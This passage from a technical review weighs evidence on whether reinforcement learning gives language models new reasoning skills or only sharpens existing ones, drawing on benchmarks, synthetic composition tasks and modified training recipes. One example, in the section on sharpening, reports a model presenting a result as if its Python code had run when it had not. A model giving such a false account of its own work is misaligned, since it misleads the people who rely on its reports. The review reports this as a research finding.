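| Base | Base | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Base | RL-trained | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| RL-trained | – | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 84.4 | 74.4 |

Training the base model on its own correct answers improved its performance on the training questions, but it solved only four more of the 500 test questions. Training it on the RL model's answers made it almost as good as the RL model. The questions and the training method were the same, so the difference must come from the answers.

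This is good evidence that RL does more than filter existing answers. It also makes formatting an unlikely explanation for RL's gain here. The base model's correct answers were all in a format the checker accepted, so fine-tuning on them should have taught the format just as well.

The result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that RL barely changed the model's pass@256, because RL can change how a model solves a problem it could already solve. A model might start with a clumsy method that usually fails, then learn one that nearly always works, and a student model can learn more from the better answers.

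Kim and colleagues go further and conclude that RL produced good responses that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the better responses may have been present but too rare to appear often among eight correct answers chosen from 256.

Sharpening is another possible explanation. Correct answers sampled from a base model still vary and include many unlikely choices of words and steps, so a student that imitates them learns to be just as variable. An RL-trained model's answers are more predictable, and so is a student trained to imitate them. This effect can be large: Tomihari and Sato's model gained 13.5 points from its own sharpened responses, without anyone checking whether they were correct. Comparing all five of Kim and colleagues' models at a low temperature would help show how much of the gain comes from predictability and how much from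 better methods.

Unlike RL, a single round of fine-tuning also doesn't learn from wrong answers or train on new samples from the improved model. A fairer substitute would repeat the sampling and filtering many times. Even so, the experiment rules out the simplest version of the sharpening account, in which one round of discarding wrong answers is enough to reproduce RL's gains.

### RL with uninformative rewards

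Talwar and colleagues cite three studies that do the opposite, keeping RL but removing information from the reward. In one, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, RL improved mathematical reasoning even when the reward had a weak or negative correlation with correctness. In another, by Yiping Wang and colleagues, training on one example produced most of the gain usually obtained from thousands. In the third, by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, rewarding a model for its own confidence worked as well as RLVR on the kind of problem used for training.

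If a coin flip decides the reward for each rollout, any given response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates cancel out on average. Any consistent improvement must therefore come from another part of the training procedure.

Clipping is one possible explanation. Suppose the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has gone up by 20%, and stops lowering it once it has gone down by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so only the limit on decreases ever applies to it. Over many random updates, this could favour tokens that were already likely, which is a form of sharpening.

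If so, the benefit should depend on how much a model has to gain from sharpening, which varies widely between models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.25 added 19.9 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their training method, at ordinary temperature, added 23 points for the Qwen model and about 3 for the Llama model. They warn that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness, and they give equal weight to results from other model families. A gain on this model alone is therefore poor evidence that it learned anything from a particular reward.

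Contamination could produce the same pattern. If a model's pretraining data included test problems with their solutions, the memorised solutions may be among its most probable responses, and any method that sharpens the model will produce them more often. Tomihari and Sato say they can't fully rule this out for the models they used. MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA are older than the Qwen2.5 models, so some of the answers power sampling produces on these tests could be memorised. Repeating the comparisons on newer problems would show how much of the gain remains.

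Sharpening can also strengthen habits from pretraining, whether or not they help. In an example from Tomihari and Sato, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with power sampling answered a geometry question correctly, but its response included Python code and presented a result as if the code had run, when it had not. Such text is common in the model's training data, so it is probable, and the power distribution favours it for that reason alone.

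RL also makes a model favour responses it was already likely to give, even when the reward depends only on correctness. Karan and Du measured how probable GRPO's MATH500 responses were under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found them more tightly concentrated at the most probable end of the range than the responses from power sampling. Ji and colleagues found that the final answers were also less varied. In eight attempts at each of 100 MATH500 questions, 83.3% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their power sampler and 58.3% for the base model at a low temperature. The power sampler was only about three points less accurate on MATH500, so the GRPO model's higher accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap in duplicates.

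## Experiments on tasks the model cannot do at first

Invented tasks rule out memorised solutions, which can distort results on public benchmarks. Researchers make up rules that don't appear in the pretraining text, check that the model fails, teach it some of what it needs, and then measure what RL adds. The model still has general skills from pretraining, such as working through a long expression in order, and these can determine whether an experiment succeeds.

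### Small improvements that multiply

The earlier example of a 20-step problem relied on small improvements multiplying. In general, if a task has N independent steps, each with success rate s, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of completing it is s^N:

| Success per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 50-step task, at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
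| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | practically 100% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | practically 100% |

If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its chance of completing a 50-step task on the first attempt rises from almost zero to about 60%. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 per step would probably be enough for it to complete the task at least once in 256 attempts. The model was already likely to get each step right, so RL could make the whole task newly solvable just by sharpening the steps.

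*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calls this rapid fall in success the multiplicative barrier and tests whether RL on single steps can overcome it. The researchers used four artificial systems of calculation. In one, the model adds moves along a number line, with numbers written in base 7 using the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. Forward "ad" means 3 forward and back "ef" means 33 back, so the total is 30 back, which the model must write as back "ec". The other three involve adding letters in groups of three, cancelling opposite knitting instructions, and combining Rubik's cube moves.

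One study trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems with one operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight after training, and the average rate in that group was 60%. Luck can't explain this, because a problem with a true success rate of 2.3%, about the highest that fits 128 failures, would give around three successes in the next 128 attempts, and the trained models succeeded at least 16 times on each of these problems.

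The researchers also tested each step separately, supplying the correct result of the previous one, and multiplied the success rates. The product correlated well with the success rate on the whole problem (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96). This supports the multiplication rule, although some correlation would appear anyway because extra steps lower both numbers.

The models may not have been competent at single steps before training. Their average reward on the single-operation training problems started near zero. The checker accepted only final answers that matched exactly, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write answers in the required notation, which would raise scores on problems of every length at once. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had done well, while Qwen lost very little.

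### Practice on single skills is not always enough

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a different result. Their task was to predict what a function does to a string of letters. As an invented example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, f turns "abc" into "cba" and g turns that into "cbaa". They first taught a model the individual functions by next-token training. According to their early write-up, RL on single functions then made the model very good at them, but the model still couldn't compose them.

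RL on simple compositions taught the model to compose pairs of functions that it had not practised together. The model also improved on chains of more than two functions, although RL had included none. The Hugging Face page for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* lists RL training data for levels 1 and 2 and a test set for level 8, so the tests apparently went far deeper than the training problems. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

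The transfer to a second task is the most informative result, because better knowledge of the string functions couldn't have caused it. RL seems to have taught the model something general about passing the result of one operation to the next. The models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* may not have needed to learn this. Nearly all were instruction-tuned, and they were tested on expressions that repeat one operation, which instruction-tuned models can already work through.

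*Select and Improve* (2026) narrows down what a model needs before RL can help. Its problems chain together short calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. All the models learned the individual calculations through SFT, but only some also saw examples that chained two calculations. The models then trained with RL on chains of three to five calculations. RL greatly improved the models that had seen chains of two but did not improve the others. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

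The difference may come from the length of the RL problems. A model that hardly ever carries a result from one part to the next will fail every rollout on a chain of three to five parts, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues included shorter compositions in RL, where a model may occasionally succeed by chance. Giving the models in *Select and Improve* two-part problems during RL instead of during SFT could test this explanation.

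*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, while RL on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. It therefore recommends training on multi-step problems with checkable answers. A model that uses software tools, for example, would practise whole workflows, in which the result of one call determines the next, as well as separate calls.

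### Combining memory with new information

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied questions that combine two different skills, recalling facts learned in training and reading facts from the prompt, whereas a chain of string functions repeats one kind of operation. They made up biographies for fictional people and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on half of them. One question asks what the business partner of a magazine's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall from training who her business partner is.

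They tested three kinds of question. Some followed a chain of relations seen in training, such as business partner and then occupation, but asked about other people. Others put familiar relations in a new combination. The hardest included a relation that had appeared in no training question. Before RL, accuracy depended heavily on the fine-tuning data (scores are percentages):

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar chains | New combinations | Unseen relations |
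|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Questions that combine them | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

SFT on combined questions worked very well for similar questions and badly for those with unseen relations. (An appendix gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for what appears to be the same test, but both are low.)

The researchers then ran RL on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of question. Models that had learned only one skill didn't generalise well. Starting with a small amount of SFT on combined questions didn't help either, even when it gave about the same initial score. Continuing with SFT instead of RL on the 12,800 questions gave the best results on familiar chains, but RL scored more than twice as high on unseen relations.

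The gain also persisted under repeated sampling when the starting model had learned the skills separately, with the RL-trained model still well ahead at 512 attempts. A starting model that had learned from combined questions caught up with its RL-trained version within 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL can create a new skill if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies the skills it has.

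Another result suggests that the new skill is smaller than it first seemed. The model that knew both parts improved substantially after training on 50 combined questions, whether by RL or SFT. So few examples can't have taught it much about the people or the relations. They may have taught it that a question can require both the prompt and memory, which its earlier training had always kept separate. Its mistakes fit this explanation. Before RL, its first error came on average 18.5% of the way along the chain and usually involved a fact in the prompt. After RL, the first error came on average 71.8% of the way along and usually involved a fact the model had to remember.

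### The shape of a solution

Testing a model on longer chains of steps is different from testing it on new arrangements of known steps, but many studies mix the two. A 2025 study by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue examines how RL interacts with pretraining and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues object that it treats longer chains of a few arithmetic operations as new skills.

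Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separate the two tests with Countdown, a number puzzle. The model must write an expression that equals a target and uses each of several given numbers once. If the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing a solution's numbers with letters gives its pattern, such as A/B + C. Two puzzles of the same size can need quite different patterns.

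The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles makes the test too easy. A random generator can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Discarding targets outside 1 to 99 then makes each multiplication or division about a tenth as likely as an addition or subtraction, so a model could score well mainly by adding and subtracting. Park and colleagues avoided this by choosing the pattern first and then finding numbers to fit it.

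After GRPO training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained the same way did only slightly better, at 75% and 45%.

To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C and every four-number pattern built from it. The 1.5B model still learned to use these patterns, first the short one and then its extensions. The base model could already write such expressions, but it rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL can therefore be seen as teaching the model when to use the patterns or as sharpening a very weak ability to do so. Park and colleagues do not choose between these interpretations.

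Some arrangements stayed hard. When the last operation was a division, the 1.5B model answered correctly 88% of the time if there were two numbers on each side of the division sign, 77% if three of the numbers came before it, and 61% if three came after it. In the last case, as in A/(B − C/D), the model must plan ahead because it writes the division sign before the part in brackets. The gap was much smaller for the 7B model, which scored 91%, 83% and 80%.

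### Getting a first success

All the methods so far need some rollouts to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a task on which none did. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a language in which the model has to write the factory as a program. A program can read and remove colours from the front of the tape, or add them to the end. In the problem family called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

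The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its average success rate is about 0.02%. GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test received a reward.

The researchers got training started by changing the reward:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. A program that handled some tapes correctly therefore scored higher than one that handled none.
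2. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs did.
3. The success rate then rose suddenly, to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every test problem.

Sun, Cao and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for learning that appears abruptly after a long period without visible progress. The first stage matters because it affects how often fully correct programs appear during training. Each training step contains 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a fully correct program appears about once every 13 steps. At 0.5%, nearly four appear in every step, which is enough for training with the stricter reward. When training continued with partial credit alone, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%.

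This is the clearest case in which RL made a family of problems solvable without a teacher's solutions. It is consistent with the argument that RL can't reinforce a success it never samples, because the staged reward gets around that limit by giving the model information about its failures that an all-or-nothing reward leaves out. The model may also have known the idea behind the solutions but been unable to express it in the new language, since finding a sequence in a string with a simple state machine is a standard problem in computer science.

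Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some puzzles worked. Training first on puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns led to nearly complete success on HAS. Training first on puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not, although the two kinds were about equally difficult for models. Partial credit also failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the share of passed test cases rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test.

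The researchers also tried to shorten the long wait before the sudden rise. Reusing earlier successful solutions in later groups of rollouts made the rise come sooner, but progress afterwards was slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the rise come sooner, but training became less stable. Even with this feedback, the model often repeated its original wrong answer.

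### Known parts and new ideas

In their second experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues used a task that the model could sometimes do. The model had to write a program that calculates where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. They trained on six features separately, including a rotating container, a moving container, gravity and several balls, and rewarded only programs that passed every test. After about 200 steps, success on the training problems jumped to 70%. By then the run had used each of the 6,000 problems less than twice on average, so most of the improvement must have come from practice on similar problems.

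The trained model could then combine features it had met separately. For example, it solved 60% to 70% of problems with both a moving container and gravity, up from nearly zero. The original model may still have been able to solve some of these problems given many attempts, because the researchers measured only average success. The gains shrank as the problems got harder, with the trained model solving 50% to 75% of easy problems but fewer than 10% of hard ones. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

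Results in mathematics were much weaker. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of separate mathematical skills and tested it on problems that needed both. The model became much better at the separate skills. In one setting, its accuracy on a geometry skill rose from 13% to about 80%. But on the combined problems, most gains were around 6 percentage points or less. For instance, training on common factors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials made the model no better at finding common factors of polynomials.

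Part of this failure may come from weak components. One skill, pattern matching, reached only 22% after RL. If a problem combines that skill with another, the multiplication rule predicts success at most about a fifth of the time. But some components were strong, and the researchers excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. Finding common factors of polynomials means adapting a method to a new kind of object, which is harder than feeding the output of f into g.

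| Study | RL trained on | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* | Single operations | Two to five operations | 22.6% of unsolved problems became solvable |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Compositions | No success at composing |
| Yuan and colleagues | Simple compositions | New and longer compositions | Success |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Separate features of a simulation | Two features together | 60–70%, from near zero |
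| *OMEGA* | Separate mathematical skills | Both skills in one problem | Mostly small gains |

Training on separate skills was enough when the model already knew a way to combine them, such as working through an expression one operation at a time or putting two pieces of simulation code in the same program. Sun, Cao and colleagues explain the difference between their results and those of *OMEGA* in a similar way.

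*OMEGA* also tested whether a model would give up a familiar method when a problem needed a different one. RL improved accuracy on the familiar problems, but accuracy on the others mostly stayed near zero. The one notable gain was 10 points, and the researchers found it came from easy cases where the old method still worked. On matrix rank problems, RL raised accuracy on the ordinary cases by 56 points but lowered it on the unusual ones from 70% to 40%. Practice on the usual method seems to have made the model use it where it didn't work.

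### New ability or sharper steps?

These studies largely agree that RL can make known skills more reliable and extend them to longer problems. Many also find that RL can teach a model to combine skills if it already knows each one and sometimes succeeds during training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes RL's success on unfamiliar tasks to new combinations of familiar steps. None of the experiments shows RL producing a method whose parts the model didn't already know.

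Researchers disagree about what to call the result. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* accepts that RL may add no new knowledge and says it amplifies single steps, but counts the ability to solve the whole problem as new. Yuan and colleagues go further and call composition itself a new skill. They argue in their early write-up that pass@k supports the sharpening account only on tasks where the base model already does well. A defender of the sharpening account could reply that passing a result to the next function is also a step, which the base model takes rarely and RL makes common.

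That reply is hard to refute, because every token already has some probability, so almost any solution looks like sharpening if one divides it finely enough. It is more useful to measure how unlikely the least likely necessary step was before training. For Manufactoria, researchers could give the starting model the first part of a correct program and see how often it continues correctly, then repeat this from later points. If the model gets every part right at least one time in ten, sharpening the individual steps explains the result. If it almost never gets one of the parts right, even when given everything before it, RL must have found something that was practically missing.

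### From invented tasks to natural ones

The synthetic experiments show that expansion is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary RL, because they provide conditions that a mixed collection of mathematics problems may not. Their designers could make sure that the model knew the parts of each task, and could train it on hundreds or thousands of problems of one kind. In the Manufactoria run, the model made about 470 attempts at each of the 742 training problems in the 450 steps before the sudden rise, and all the problems needed much the same method. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, the model made about 77 attempts at each problem, and the problems covered many areas of mathematics. Sun, Cao and colleagues warn that the model may get too little practice on the few very hard problems in a large mixed set for this kind of learning to begin, and that if it did begin, an average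 score would hide the improvement on those problems.

Partial credit is also easier to give in some subjects than others. Programs come with test cases, and a proof checker can confirm individual steps of a formal proof. An ordinary mathematics problem has only a final answer to check, and a number that is nearly right may come from a wrong method. The multiplication rule may also be less accurate for natural problems, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once.

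There is little direct evidence from natural tasks. Park and colleagues looked for their Countdown pattern in an RL-trained model that writes formal proofs. Among proofs that split into two parts, the longer part came second in 35% of those in the model's SFT data and 29% of those it wrote for the same problems after RL. This matches the difficulty with planning ahead that they found in Countdown. But they didn't have the model from just before RL, so they compared against its SFT data instead, and SFT itself may have caused some of the change.

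*OMEGA* comes closer to natural mathematics, since its problems require roughly the same knowledge as AIME, and combining skills worked least well there. However, its RL runs used only 1,000 training problems for each setting, and the model practised the skills separately. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that RL on some combined problems would have worked better. Training on a few combinations of *OMEGA*'s skills and testing on different ones would show whether skills are harder to combine in mathematics or the model just hadn't practised combining them.

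## Changed recipes, longer runs and larger models

Most of the runs behind the sharpening account used similar recipes: GRPO or a close relative, a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer, and a few thousand mathematics problems. The limit observed in those runs may apply to RL in general or only to that recipe. Researchers have tested this by changing the recipe. Some changes affect only how the model learns from its own attempts. Others add a teacher's solutions, and any gains from these are weaker evidence about RL because distillation alone can extend what a model solves.

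### Extra weight for rare correct answers

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, however rarely the model writes such a solution. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used it to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had already been through SFT, to write mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess can't pass. The researchers found that GRPO affected common and rare solutions very differently.

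The model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. For the first 800 theorems, the researchers ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked which had become more probable by the end of training. The more probable a proof was at the start, the more often training had raised its probability, and the rarest correct proofs almost never gained. This rank bias matters because pass@k at large k rises mainly when the model improves on problems it rarely solves.

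The remedy is an "unlikeliness reward", which pays less for common correct proofs:

reward for a correct proof = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

G is the number of rollouts, and the most probable rollout has rank 0. Wrong proofs still earn nothing, while a correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most probable rollout and nearly 1 if it is the least probable.

Repeating the update on the same batch also helped. The common proofs reach the clipping limit first, and after that only the rarer ones keep gaining. But each extra update adds about 70 seconds to the 120 seconds needed to write and check a batch of proofs.

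With 32 attempts per theorem, the model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems before training, 7,860 during training with ordinary GRPO, and 8,065 during training with both changes to GRPO. Each theorem came up only once in training, so the model had not practised on it before these attempts. In a larger run, the new recipe raised pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%, a gain of about 11 theorems. On miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, pass@128 rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

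DeepSeek's own RL-trained version of the same model, which used GRPO without the unlikeliness reward, scored 87.5% and 51.2% on these two tests. Ordinary GRPO can therefore also improve a model's score at 128 attempts. But DeepSeek has not released the theorems it trained on, which may include some of the 200 held-out ones.

The new recipe also used a KL penalty five times as heavy. In a separate run, the heavier penalty alone prevented the loss at large k but did not substantially improve on the starting model.

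*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines extra weight for rare successes with stronger penalties for failure. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when few others in its group succeed, and none when all of them do. Every wrong rollout gets an additional −1, even if the whole group fails. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its accuracy on olympiad problems from 25.0% to 38.6% and its pass@256 from 74.4% to 75.3%, while GRPO lowered pass@256 to 72.0%.

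The largest gain at 256 attempts was on AIME 2024, from 70.0% to 76.8%, but that is a difference of only two problems, and more varied guesses could explain it.

### Rewarding a group of attempts

A more direct way to improve pass@k is to train for it. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that users often sample several responses and look for one that works, so training could maximise the chance that at least one is correct.

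Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derive the advantages this requires. They take N rollouts and consider every possible group of k among them. A group earns 1 if it contains a correct response and 0 otherwise. If c of the N rollouts are correct, the average group reward is

R = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

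This is the standard estimate of pass@k, now used as a training signal. A correct rollout gets the advantage √((1 − R)/R). A wrong rollout gets a smaller penalty than under GRPO, because some of its groups also contain a correct response. With 8 rollouts and k = 4, the formulas give:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4 training, correct | Pass@4 training, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
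| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

The only success on a problem counts 2.65 times as much as each success on a problem with four under GRPO, and more than eight times as much under pass@4 training. Once five rollouts succeed, every group of four contains a success, so the problem has no effect on pass@4 training. Pass@k training therefore concentrates on hard problems, but as the first row shows, a problem on which every attempt fails has no effect under either method.

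Pass@k training can also preserve variety. Suppose method A works on half of the problems, method B works on the other half, and the model can't distinguish the two halves. Always using A gives 50% for both accuracy and pass@2. Choosing a method at random on each attempt also gives 50% accuracy, but raises pass@2 to 75%. Ordinary training rewards the two strategies equally, while pass@k training rewards the random choice more. In the experiments, pass@k training kept the model's wrong answers more varied than ordinary training did.

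Chen, Qin and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Qwen models on logic puzzles from a collection called Enigmata. Scores are percentages:

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

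Changing the objective made a large difference to the smaller model but little to the larger one. On the "crypto" puzzles, the 7B model started at 0.1% and reached 1.2% with ordinary training, or 96.9% with pass@k training followed by ordinary training. The 32B model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. So the ordinary 7B run seems to have got stuck well short of what RL could achieve with that model, although the two-stage run may also have benefited from extra training.

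Chen, Qin and colleagues trained with values of k from 4 to 16, so these results concern small numbers of attempts. At these values of k, RL can raise pass@k just by improving on problems the starting model would nearly always solve within 256 attempts.

### Flatter optimisation

*Flat-RLVR*, from October 2026, leaves the reward alone and changes how the weights move. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, an established technique that favours solutions whose quality changes little when the weights change slightly. Every few training steps, the algorithm does the following:

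1. It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that makes the training objective worse fastest.
2. It calculates the gradient there.
3. It returns to the original weights and applies that gradient.

GRPO can widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a common and a rare correct response to the same problem. The paper derives a correction that might protect rare solutions by slowing this widening. The correction slows it if, over the whole run, it outweighs the terms left out of the approximation. This condition isn't guaranteed, but in a test on a small Qwen model, the gap grew less than under GRPO and the rare responses kept more of their probability.

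On five mathematics tests with 256 attempts per problem, GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems and gained 5.4%, while the flatter version lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. These averages weight each test equally, so one problem on a 30-question AIME set moves them by 0.67 points. The 3.5-point drop in losses could therefore come from about five AIME problems, and the 0.9-point rise in gains from one or two.

The test conditions also seem to have kept the model from solving many problems within its ability. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 72.7% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 97.0% for their RL-trained version of the same model. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may explain part of the gap. If so, some apparent gains and losses may be due to solutions becoming shorter or longer.

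The evidence for a smaller loss is more convincing, because average pass@256 improved in all six comparisons across two small models and three RL algorithms. Several individual differences were within the margin of error.

Compared with the starting models, the changed recipes mostly recover what GRPO loses. All scores are percentages:

| Changed recipe and starting model | Test | Attempts | Start | GRPO | Changed recipe |
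|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikeliness reward, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 200 held-out theorems | 128 | 83.1 | 87.5 (DeepSeek's run) | 88.8 |
| AGPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 256 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 96.6 |
| AGPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Olympiad | 256 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| Flat-GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Five mathematics tests | 256 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Flat-GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Five mathematics tests | 256 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
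| Flat-GRPO, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | MBPP (programming) | 256 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

Much of the shrinkage therefore seems to come from the usual recipe rather than from RL itself. The evidence for expansion is weaker. The clearest gain is in theorem proving, where DeepSeek did nearly as well with ordinary GRPO. On the programming test, the model trained with the changed recipe still did worse than the model it started from.

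### Longer responses and denser rewards

Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue in a blog post that the sharpening account is largely right, but only when training limits responses to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, uses a narrow set of problems, and gives a reward of 0 or 1. Under these conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever has already worked. Each success makes the same approach more likely, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again.

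Their evidence on rewards comes from their own earlier work, which compared RL that rewarded only the final answer with RL that also rewarded intermediate steps, known as dense rewards. On hard problems that the starting model had failed to solve with 256 samples, the model trained with final-answer rewards rarely succeeded, while the one trained with dense rewards solved many.

Setlur and Kumar conclude that the second model had found strategies absent from the starting model. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since 256 failed attempts don't rule out rare successes. Like the Manufactoria experiment with partial credit, it does show that the form of the reward matters. Whether dense rewards add outside information depends on their source. Test cases come from the same checker as the final reward, but a model that scores steps may contain information that the student lacks.

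Longer responses could also help by letting a model chain skills it already has. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A model that can do both, but rarely does them together, could learn to propose a solution, check it, and try again if the check fails. Responses with more rounds of proposing and checking succeed more often, so RL reinforces them and the model's responses get longer. Setlur and Kumar regard this as discovery, because the starting model would hardly ever write such a long chain.

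However, such a gain may also reflect many attempts packed into one response. Suppose a model finds a solution once in 1,000 tries, and RL teaches it to make ten tries in each response and recognise a correct one. Its pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%. The starting model could match this with 2,560 short responses, which might use about the same number of tokens. RL has then expanded what the model can do with a given number of responses, but not with a given number of tokens. The trained model can still pick out the correct solution itself, whereas the starting model's samples need an outside checker.

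### A little help from a teacher

None of these methods helps much if the model can't produce even a partly useful attempt. Cai and colleagues add a teacher at that point, in a procedure they call boundary-aware curriculum RL. Each round has three stages:

1. **Find the boundary.** The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, in three separate runs. Problems that take between 33 and 256 attempts on average form the "Frontier" group, and those it can't solve form the "Beyond" group.
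2. **Teach a few problems.** A teacher model writes structured solutions to 10 problems from each group, chosen from those closest to the group's easier edge. The solutions include a check halfway through and a look at an alternative method. The student trains on them with SFT.
3. **Practise with RL.** The student trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but still includes some it can solve.

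The researchers ran three rounds on each of five models. The standard number of taught problems is 20 per round, but an appendix shows that some rounds used as many as 43, for a total of 60 to 103 per model. They then measured pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaging the three tests gives these changes from the starting model, in percentage points:

| Starting model | Plain RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
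|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The average for plain RLVR hides large differences between models. Qwen3-8B gained 14 points without a teacher and did better with plain RLVR than with the curriculum on two of the three tests. If these scores are right, ordinary RL can substantially increase the number of problems one model solves within 256 attempts and reduce the number another solves by just as much.

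But some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' solutions, scores only 15.2% on its first attempt at MATH500. Wu and colleagues measured 85% for a much smaller distilled model. Perhaps many responses hit a length limit before reaching an answer. If so, training could raise pass@256 by teaching the model to finish in time, without improving its mathematics.

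The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B with the curriculum, the main table gives a first-attempt score of 63.9% on MATH500, but the appendix gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one table lists 86 test problems as unsolved before training, while the percentages in another imply 53.

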